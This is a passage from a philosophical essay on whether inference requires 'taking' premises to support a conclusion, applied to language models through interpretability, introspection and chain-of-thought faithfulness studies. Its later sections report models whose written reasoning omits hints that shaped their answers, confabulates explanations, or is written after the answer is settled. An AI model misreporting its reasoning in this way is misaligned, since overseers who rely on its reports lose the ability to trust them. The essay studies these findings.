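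People categorise in this way too, often without knowing what they are responding to. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, describes a customer who concludes that a post office clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, her expressions and how she handles the packages, but couldn't identify these cues or connect them with kindness. In another example, a diner who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides it is yucky. Without realising it, the diner is responding to the salt, the grease, arguments against eating meat, and the fact that a disliked acquaintance loves pepperoni.

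"Reckoning" is Siegel's word for taking. She argues that reckoning makes most sense as part of a view that people who infer can become aware of why they do so, but neither the customer nor the diner can. She thinks they still infer, because how good their conclusions are depends on what led to them. An acquaintance's tastes, for example, are a poorer reason to reject a pizza than too much salt. Siegel calls this epistemic dependence and treats it as the hallmark of inference.

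Boghossian could say that the customer intuits that the clerk is kind, or even sees it. But Siegel stipulates that the experience doesn't present the clerk as kind, and the reply about intuition has the same difficulty here as with the bicycle ride. Boghossian might do better to say that the customer reckons that something about the clerk shows that she is kind. Since the customer couldn't say what, this reckoning could only cause the judgment, and wouldn't give the customer's own reason for it. Siegel argues that this sort of view is unstable.

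Her hallmark also excludes the depressive, because his belief about the world's suffering would be no worse founded if he turned out not to be having fun. But the hallmark identifies inferences by their effects on justification, so we would still want to know which psychological process has those effects.

### A feeling that the step is right

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to keep the taking condition while allowing that animals infer. He agrees with Marcus that a taking with propositional content starts a regress, even if it is an intuition. But he worries that without any taking, inference becomes something that merely happens to a thinker. He therefore proposes an unreflective taking, which consists of certain dispositions and a feeling.

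The dispositions serve to keep the thinker's picture of the world accurate and coherent. Melis gives the example of Sam, who hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams played each other that day, so Barcelona's win is a good reason to think so. But Sam hates Real Madrid and would have reached the same conclusion from almost anything. For this to be an inference, she would have to be disposed not to draw the conclusion unless the premises gave it reasonable support, as far as she could tell, and to give it up if she lost a premise and had no other reason for it.

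The feeling is a sense of being right or wrong, which psychologists have studied in people and animals. In one kind of experiment, the subject sees a pattern of dots and earns a reward for choosing the correct symbol, "dense" or "sparse". A wrong choice brings a delay. Once subjects have mastered the task, the experimenters add a third symbol that skips to the next pattern without reward or delay. Humans and other animals choose it mainly in borderline cases. Melis attributes this to a feeling of uncertainty that makes them hesitate. He adopts Nicholas Shea's suggestion that such feelings can also be about the step from premises to a conclusion. If the step feels right, the thinker draws the conclusion. The feeling is the same for modus ponens as for an induction and has no proposition as its content, so Melis thinks it does not start a regress.

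Great apes may be able to make inferences without taking their premises to support their conclusions. In an experiment by Josep Call, apes saw an experimenter put food behind a screen that hid two cups. The experimenter then removed the screen and showed that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other cup. This looks like reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", though Melis allows that the apes might simply update a mental picture of where the food is.

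The dispositions exclude the depressive because his gloomy thought isn't sensitive to whether his fun supports it. The feeling's contribution is less clear. The research Melis cites suggests that people's sense of being right follows the plausibility of the conclusion more closely than the validity of the step. A feeling that depends mostly on the conclusion hardly amounts to taking the premises to support it. Melis answers that the feeling gives only rough initial guidance, is fairly reliable in simple cases, and improves with practice. But people can have the feeling about steps they know are bad, so it seems to fail Hlobil's commitment criterion for the same reason intuition does.

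### What these accounts would require of a machine

None of these accounts requires a machine to write down that its premises support its conclusion. Most of them concern what produces the conclusion, so we can ask what a machine would need to satisfy them and what evidence would suggest that it lacks it. Melis's account is a special case because an internal signal might guide a machine's steps, as a feeling of rightness guides a person's, without the machine feeling anything.

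| Account | What a machine would need | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's Simple Proposal | To accept the conclusion for the reason that it accepts the premises, and for no further reason | The conclusion stays the same when the premises change, or something else, such as what the user wants to hear, helps to explain it |
| Kornblith's content-based transitions | Belief-like states that interact because of what they represent | What the states represent makes no difference to what follows |
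| Bare inferential transitions | Sentence-like states, and built-in rules that apply to their structure whatever they are about | The transitions work only for familiar subject matter, or new evidence cannot change them and only retraining can |
| Rich inferential transitions | The same, with a disposition to form the thought "p, therefore q" | It makes the step but is disposed to reject it |
| Buckner's categorisation | Flexible judgments of similarity, and sensitivity to how good the match is | A poor match leads to the same response as a good one |
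| Siegel's epistemic dependence | Conclusions that are better or worse founded depending on the states that led to them, whether or not it can report those states | The states that led to the conclusion cannot themselves be reasonable or unreasonable, like those of early vision |
| Melis's unreflective taking | Dispositions that are sensitive to support and keep its states coherent, and a feeling of rightness that influences whether it goes ahead | It would draw the same conclusion from almost anything, or its confidence has no influence on the step |

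## Must taking be conscious?

Could an internal signal be a taking if it guided a machine's steps the way the feeling of rightness Melis describes guides a person's, but the machine felt nothing? That depends on whether taking has to be conscious, and in what sense.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. A state is accessible if the thinker can report it and use it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. In people the two usually go together, but they are different ideas, and they allow three readings of the taking condition:

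- The phenomenal reading: the woman who remembers the rain must experience it as supporting her conclusion.
- The availability reading: she can infer without such an experience, but she must be aware of why she draws the conclusion, or able to become aware of it.
- The tacit reading: the taking only has to guide her, even if she could never become aware of it.

### Rules for using a phone

Boghossian's *What is inference?* covers only conscious inferences that the person makes. In 2018 he still holds that the woman is aware of her premise and conclusion, but that only the tacit aim and taking guide her from one to the other.

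Besides the lift, his examples of tacit guidance include using an iPhone with a home button. A new owner explicitly learns to rest a finger on the button, wait a second for the phone to read her fingerprint, and then press. After a while she does this automatically, but she still grasps the rules, because otherwise she couldn't work the phone. If the phone doesn't respond, she tries to recall the rule she has been following and goes through it explicitly again.

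The owner was once conscious of these rules and can become conscious of them again. Boghossian can't require that every taking was once conscious, since he thinks the rules of reasoning have probably guided people tacitly from the start. It is less clear whether he can allow takings that could never become conscious.

The human visual system works as if light came from above, so people see a disc that is brighter at the top as a bump and one that is brighter at the bottom as a dent. They don't hold this assumption as a view, and nobody blames them when a picture lit from below fools them. Boghossian excludes such processes from his account because the person has no rational control over them. If the woman's taking were equally inaccessible to her, it might help explain why she reaches her conclusion, but it would hardly be her own view of the evidence. It also wouldn't explain why we can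 hold her responsible for her inference, which is what Boghossian introduced tacit takings to explain.

A defender of the tacit reading could reply that a state belongs to the person because of its connections with her other beliefs. The bump still looks like a bump after she learns where the light is, but her taking would change if she learned that the city had covered its streets with a roof. This is a reasonable way to distinguish the two without mentioning consciousness, but it doesn't explain why it should be impossible for her to notice a state that responds to everything else she believes.

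Boghossian also lists speaking a language as an example of tacit guidance, though it differs from using the phone. Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few of them ever learned a rule about this, and few could state one. They can only tell when the order is wrong. Takings may be similar, since a thinker at Boghossian's level 1.75 can't name the principle behind her inference. The availability reading should therefore require only that the woman can become aware that this rain supports this conclusion, not that she can recover a general rule.

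The state that guided the woman has to be available to her. It isn't enough that she can work out a good reason afterwards, when someone asks, because even the self-deceived detective can sincerely cite the fingerprints.

### Reasons to require consciousness

Valaris gives one reason to require some awareness. People judge other people's emotions from subtle cues in their faces and behaviour, often without being aware of the cues. He denies that these judgments are inferences, because the system that produces them is opaque to the person. This supports the availability reading, but it won't persuade Siegel, who thinks the customer in the post office does infer that the clerk is kind.

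Marcus describes inference as consciousness of necessity, but he doesn't mean consciousness in the phenomenal sense. He counts his belief that his name is Eric as "in consciousness" even when he has no experience of it. He also doesn't identify having a belief in mind with inner speech, since a person can silently say a contradiction to herself. His worry about thinkers who are moved blindly supports requiring that they appreciate how their premises support their conclusions, but he gives no reason to think this appreciation must feel like anything.

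In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle defended a more general link between unconscious mental states and consciousness. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state is mental only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. Mental states present things in one way and not another. For example, a man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle argues that no description of the man's behaviour or neurons could settle which he wants. But while his desire is unconscious, it consists only of neural activity, so it can be a desire for water only because it could cause a conscious desire for water. By the same reasoning, a taking that could never become conscious would be neural machinery and not a mental state. A critic could reply that facts about behaviour and neurons can settle what the man wants. If he has separate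 internal representations of water and of H₂O, and only one of them leads him to go to the tap, this already seems to be a difference in how he thinks of what he wants.

Anders Nes and Timothy Chan's collection *Inference and Consciousness* (2019) contains two essays that help the case that taking must be conscious. Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe argue that theories of unconscious inference in vision are tenable only if "representation" is a technical term that keeps little of its ordinary meaning. If so, vision provides no example of unconscious inference in the sense that concerns Boghossian. David Henderson, Terry Horgan and Matjaž Potrč argue that background information can affect what a conscious thought is like without appearing in consciousness. For example, someone who gets a joke doesn't think through all the facts that make it funny, but those facts affect how it strikes her.

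The comparison with jokes suggests a weaker phenomenal reading, which quick inferences might satisfy. The woman may have no conscious thought about support, but the rain may still strike her as settling the question about the streets. But the depressive's gloomy thought may also strike him as fitting the moment, so a defender of this reading would have to explain how an experience of support differs from an experience of fittingness.

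### Thinking without consciousness

Other philosophers see no need for consciousness at all. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, citing the philosopher Jacob Berger but not arguing for it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that bare inferential transitions need not be conscious, and their evidence includes the experiment in which people saw "p" too briefly to notice it.

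That experiment is weaker evidence for unconscious inference than it may seem. The participants read the conditional consciously, and the researchers measured how easily they processed "q", not whether they came to believe it. The students who endured a harsh initiation did come to believe that their fraternity was excellent, but unconscious inference is one explanation of that result, not something the researchers observed.

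Even if both cases are unconscious inferences, they don't support the tacit reading in particular. Nothing in them indicates that the person, besides moving from premises to conclusion, also had an unconscious view about what the premises support. A critic of the taking condition can say that such people infer without any taking. Boghossian could say that the taking is tacit, but he would need a reason to posit it. Responsibility provides little reason here, since we rarely hold people responsible for steps they could not have noticed.

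### If a system has no experience

Suppose a language model has no experience of any kind. On the phenomenal reading, it can't take anything to support anything. If the taking condition is also true, the model never infers, and nothing researchers find in its activations could show otherwise.

On the tacit reading, a model's lack of experience doesn't matter. But it is then hard to say what a model would need beyond a mechanism that gets it from premises to conclusion. If any such mechanism contains a tacit taking, so does a learned link between "rain" and "wet", and the condition no longer separates inference from association.

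The consequences of the availability reading depend on what "aware" means. If the thinker must be able to make her taking phenomenally conscious, as Searle's principle would suggest, a system without experience is excluded again. If the taking only has to be accessible, so that the system can report it and reason with it, a system without experience could qualify. Two recent studies of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, tested for this kind of access.

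### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model can put into words. They started from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, in a "global workspace", while most processing happens without awareness. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

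Their method measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the activations in the last layer. For each layer ℓ they computed an average over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations in layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Researchers can use this average to list the words that a given set of activations tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

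In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activations for soccer with those for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also divided the activations for each concept into a part that the lens could read, which made up only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Across fourteen categories such as sports and countries, changing the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed the remainder.

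The model uses these readable states for more than naming things. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the state for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

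Other information guides the model without passing through these states. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written so it can break each line in the right place. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines.

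This is similar to the phone example. The character count guides the line breaks without being accessible, and becomes accessible when a question requires it. If a language model had takings, they might be tacit in the same way, not in use for report but available when a question requires them. But a character count isn't a view about what supports what, and the experiments don't show that the model has such a view, for two reasons.

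Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows separate concepts but not how they fit together. Suppose it found "rain", "wet" and "therefore" while a model was answering the question about the streets. The list would be the same whether the model took the rain to support a conclusion about the streets or took the wet streets to support a conclusion about the rain, so it wouldn't show the direction of the taking.

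The exchanges also change the information the model uses, not any view about what that information supports. If "ant" leads to "6", the model is using the animal to reach the number of legs. But a system that went from "ant" to "6" with no view about whether one supports the other would give the same answer.

One experiment comes a little closer to showing a taking. The researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and when the researchers swapped these, the model's choice reversed. But a state that represents repeating a choice is more like the tennis player's intention to hit a backhand than like a taking, because it concerns what to do.

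Asking a model about its experiences cannot show whether the phenomenal reading excludes it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the states that the lens reads most strongly, the models still wrote fluently about their own processing but used much less of the language of experience. The same happened when the models described how another person felt on opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The suppression seems to have affected a general ability to write about experience, which a model could have whether or not it experiences anything.

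### Access to the reason

The availability reading requires that the woman be able to become aware of why she draws her conclusion, not only of what she is thinking about. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, make a related distinction in their contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They distinguish the global availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and uses it in its reasoning. They think Claude has a form of global availability but find only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also mention earlier research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the result.

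Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models can report their own states. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a certain word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the word. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. He ran the experiment on nine Claude models with 50 words.

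Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine models, noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have learned about the injection by reading its own answer. When he injected nothing, none of the models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make the models say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

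Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns something closer to a reason. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but he wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended. It also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

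People also explain choices they didn't make. In choice blindness experiments, which Dehaene and Naccache mention, people choose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Many then explain why they preferred the face they rejected. Opus 4.1's claim that it had meant to say "bread" depended on its earlier activations, so the model had some access to them. But its explanation of where the word came from was false. A thinker with access to a taking should be able to explain that correctly.

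Lindsey injected patterns for single words and left whole propositions to future research. A pattern for "rain" isn't a pattern for the thought that the rain supports a conclusion. He also didn't show directly that a model represents an injected thought as its own, though he argues that the model could hardly answer the question about injection otherwise. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open-source models and found that the models can detect that something unusual has happened even when they can't reliably identify it. This kind of signal is more like Melis's feeling that a step is wrong than like a view about which premises support which conclusion.

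To show that a model has access to a taking, researchers would first have to keep the premises and conclusion the same and find activations that differ depending on whether the model treats the rain as supporting the conclusion. Changing those activations should then affect both whether the model draws the conclusion and the reasons it reports.

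## Does a written chain of thought show that a model takes its premises to support its answer?

A taking would be hard to find in a model's activations, and a written chain of thought doesn't establish one either, though it may seem to. Asked about the streets, a model may write that it rained, that if it rained the streets are wet, and "so the streets are wet". If a person wrote this, we would assume that she took the rain to support her conclusion and drew the conclusion because of that. We can't assume either about a model, because it may write "so" only because people do, and it might have answered "wet" whatever it had written first.

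### What a model's "therefore" expresses

McHugh and Way suggest that "so" works like "ouch", which expresses pain without reporting it. Even if that is right, a person's "so" is good evidence that she is inferring, because people seldom say it when they aren't. A model's "so" may not be good evidence of inference, because pretraining makes a model likely to put words like "so" and "therefore" where human writers often put them, between premises and a conclusion. A model could learn where these words go without any view about what supports what, just as a student can learn that proofs end with "therefore" before she understands one.

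The word "so" may express something when a model writes it, even though the model learned the word from human text, since children also learn it by hearing other people use it. It matters more whether the model's use of the word now depends on anything like a view that the premises support the answer, or only on the kind of text it is writing.

An example in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it is to tell whether a model takes its premises to support its answer. The question was what percentage of Huhulians own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its chain to 20% and let it continue. It correctly calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not one of the five options, and wrote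 that the answer was "therefore" 4.67%. But 6% doesn't support 4.67%, and the 7.2% option was slightly closer to 6%. Still, a student in an exam might also write "therefore" before an option she picked because it looked close enough.

A written sentence also doesn't show what attitude, if any, the model has to it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that chains of thought come "pre-interpreted", because they consist of sentences that people can read. He also stresses that a system can represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. When a model writes "so the streets are wet", it may be concluding that they are wet, supposing that they are, or continuing a text in which somebody concludes it. The words are the same in each case, so to tell the cases apart we need to know what role the words play in producing the answer.

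### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues tested this role by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changed. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged about four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without one less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third set of elementary science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. A chain raised the model's score on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while on the easier of the two school science sets the model scored 96% with or without one.

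An answer can depend on a chain of thought that doesn't improve it. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised the model's score by only about one point, yet its answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other set of questions except algebra. This doesn't count against the idea that the model was inferring, since people also follow bad reasoning to bad conclusions.

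In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, as with the Huhulians, and the original model continued from there. The sets of questions ranked in nearly the same order as in the first test. In a third test, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit seems to come from the sentences' meaning rather than their exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps the subject matter, so it would also preserve a link between two subjects.

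On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the model with 175 billion did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing one.

On the easy science questions, the model writes sentences that support its answer, but it would have given the same answer without them. So we can't say that it inferred the answer from those sentences, though it may have inferred it during a forward pass before writing anything.

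### Reasons that the chain leaves out

Other researchers look for influences on a model's answer that are missing from its chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased the worked examples before a question. One way to do this is to make the correct answer the same letter in every example. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains contained other explanations, with no reference to the bias.

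Models trained to reason do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and counted how often a chain mentioned a hint that the model had used. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives their figure for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as 39%, and reports 74.8% from its own repeat of the test. The later experiment used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of remark as a mention, and the model may have changed in the meantime. These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers set up the test. Even on the higher figure, the chain omits the hint in about one in four cases where the hint influenced the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans also found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than other models do.

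Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Any short text has to omit most of what happened in the network, so the chain may be incomplete rather than false. They gave models three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, a line of metadata that contained the answer, and black squares beside the marked option. At least 80% of the chains from three small models counted as unfaithful when judged by whether they mentioned the hint. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced such chains with three dots, the models often changed their answers, in some settings more than half the time. So a chain that didn't mention the hint could still affect the answer.

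Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and c the chain that the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the same question with a hint, and cₕ the chain that the model writes for that version without mentioning the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

Direct effect = E[p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

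To measure the direct effect, the researchers showed the model the hint but gave it the chain it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but gave the model the chain it had written with the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The chain alone could move a model towards the hinted answer, even though neither the question nor the chain mentioned the professor.

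Generally, the direct effect was larger for the metadata hint and the indirect effect was larger for the black squares. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. The researchers acknowledge that the other model they used to detect mentions of a hint was often wrong. However, the dots made a similar difference when the researchers kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

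Suppose the professor hint explains why a model wrote three sentences of chemistry in favour of option B, and those sentences explain why it answered B. Similarly, a historian who wants her grandfather to be innocent may look only for evidence in his favour. Her wish determines which premises she has, but she still infers his innocence from them. The comparison is weaker if the hint also affects the answer directly. Wright's Simple Proposal requires the thinker's reason to explain the move completely, and the chemistry would then explain only part of the model's move to B.

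### Steps written after the answer is settled

Reasoning models can write for pages, and much of that text may come too late to affect the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain. First, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Second, they cut the chain off and made the model answer at once. Third, they had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, that text indicated. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion).

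On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, while the monitor needed much more text. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the chain began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

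On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved as the chain went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so a fair amount of the model's text may have lagged behind its answer even on the hard questions.

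They call the text a model writes after it is internally confident "performative", which may be too harsh. A person with a strong hunch may go through the alternatives to check it, and she isn't performing just because the hunch survives. The 215 responses can't show that such checks have no effect, because the researchers selected only responses in which the model's confidence never dropped. In another response, to a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90%, but its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2.

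In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the point in a chain of thought after which more text makes little difference to the answer. They studied three smaller open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only problems the model got wrong without a chain. After each sentence i, they made the model answer and recorded the probability pᵢ it assigned to its preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models, this jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to settle at a single sentence. The boundary came after 43–68% of the chain in GPT-OSS-20B and after only 13–23% in Google's Gemma 4.

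To see whether the text before the boundary mattered more, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for competition mathematics:

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the alterations came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers left the earlier text intact when they altered the later text, but removed the later text when they altered the earlier text. Still, the difference is large, and it shows that the answer depends on which figures the model wrote, not just on whether it wrote something. The table also suggests that "epiphenomenal", the paper's term for the text after the boundary, is too strong. Altering half the numbers there changed the answer in 28% of runs, so text that isn't needed for an answer can still change it. Scalena and colleagues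 caution that the later text may have uses their method can't detect, since it measures only what a model would answer if it were stopped.

Words of doubt offer a rare chance to compare what a model writes with its internal state. Boppana and colleagues found reconsiderations, realisations and changes of direction in 2.0% of steps when DeepSeek-R1 was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. Such remarks therefore carry some information about uncertainty, but they also appear when the probe detects none. They didn't reliably occur just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, and Scalena and colleagues found that hedging was common after the commitment boundary. If a model can write "wait" without being uncertain, it could presumably write "therefore" without a taking.

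Some sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer without being premises. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had two small reasoning models rewrite their chains from a given sentence onwards and measured how far the final answers shifted. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more effect than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. This makes sense, because a plan determines which calculations follow, but a plan to try factorising doesn't support the answer that results. Likewise, a detective's decision to look for fingerprints may determine whom he accuses, but it isn't evidence against anybody. So showing that the answer would have been different without a sentence isn't enough to show that the sentence served as a premise.

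### Help from tokens that mean nothing

A chain might help a model because of what its sentences mean, or just because extra tokens give the network more room to compute. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, objects that many experiments vary the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once. One way to separate the effect of meaning from that of extra computation is to replace the chain with filler, such as a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this and found no benefit from the filler, so extra computation alone could not explain why chains helped their model.

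Later experiments showed that this was not a limit of the technology. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero, where each item is a group of digits and only the last digit of each sum counts. The model was always right when there were dots between the list and the answer, but had low accuracy without them. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. One position can add up a pair of items, a later layer can look for a third item that completes the sum, and the last position can check whether any of the others found one. The model learned to use the dots this way only when its training also included written solutions that divided the problem into independent parts. More natural step-by-step solutions didn't teach it.

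Large models can now use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On chains of simple equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The paper also cites work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

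DeepSeek V3's answer depends causally on what the network holds at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different numerical facts, and copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question into its run on the other. In 13% of cases the model then gave the first question's answer, and in more cases that answer became much more probable. But nobody would say that the model takes a row of dots to support the conclusion that Mozart's age plus 93 is 128.

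This weakens any argument that relies only on an answer changing when researchers delete the chain, because the answer would also change if they deleted useful dots. To show that a model uses a text's content, they have to change that content, as Lanham and colleagues did by inserting mistakes and Scalena and colleagues did by altering numbers.

Dots also can't do everything that written steps can. Every dot goes through the same fixed number of layers, so adding dots allows more calculations side by side but not a longer series in which each calculation needs the previous result. Pfau and colleagues explain that some problems, such as finding whether two points in a large network are connected, probably need such a series, which written steps make possible. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 was given dots, it spread the intermediate results of the equations over them, much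 as it normally spreads them over the layers of a single pass. When it used written steps, each result appeared in its activations just before it wrote that result down.

Another kind of experiment trains a model on text that looks like reasoning but has no connection to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained several versions of a model to find paths through mazes. Some learned from correct records of a search, which list the squares it examined and their costs. Others learned from records that belonged to different mazes, and others from solutions alone. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on five sets of mazes, each generated in a different way.

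| Training data | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct records | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped records | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The model trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record alongside a correct path, yet it solved nearly every maze in the first two sets, so it clearly didn't find the paths by following a valid search on the page. However, it beat the model that wrote no record only on the fifth set, by half a point, and did much worse on the fourth. On the third set, correct records raised accuracy by about 21 points, while swapped ones didn't raise it at all. The results therefore don't show that swapped records help as much as correct ones. More tellingly, when the model trained on correct records faced the fourth set, only about a third of its correct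 paths came with a valid record, so it often reached the right answer after steps that didn't lead there.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens...*, argue that nobody should call a model's chain of thought a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They think these names imply that the text resembles the steps a person might take and that it lets users see how the model works. The maze experiments partly support them, because they show that a text can look like a search and come just before a correct answer without being the search that found it. But this does not show that every chain is unrelated to its answer. The altered numbers in competition mathematics had a large effect on the answers, so each kind of chain should be tested separately.

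### People who misreport their reasons

Chalmers compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always reveals how the person reasons. People can sincerely give wrong explanations of their choices. In the choice blindness experiments, many participants gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

Someone can make an inference and then give a false account of it. Suppose a doctor infers from the pattern of a child's rash that the child has measles, but writes in the notes that she worked it out from the fever. She gave the wrong reason, but she did infer the diagnosis. Another doctor might write the same note after thinking of measles only because she had read about it, without inferring anything from the rash or the fever. Both notes are false, so learning that a note is false doesn't tell us whether its writer made an inference.

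The hint experiments don't settle whether a model takes the hint to support its answer. If a model reads that a Stanford professor favours option B, and answers B after writing only about chemistry, it may have inferred the answer from the professor's opinion. That would be a sensible inference, though the chain reported a different one. Similarly, a model that adds two numbers correctly and then misdescribes its method has still added them. But the hint may instead have made B more probable without the model treating it as a reason for anything. A run of examples that all have the answer A could also serve as a premise, though for a rather poor induction. Faithfulness tests show that the chain omits an influence, but not what kind of influence it was.

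Unlike the doctor's note, a model's chain comes before its answer, and the model reads the chain as it continues writing. So a chain that begins as a rationalisation can become the way the model actually reaches its answer. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava found suggest that this happens, with the hint influencing the chain and the chain then influencing the answer. A person can do much the same when she talks herself into something.

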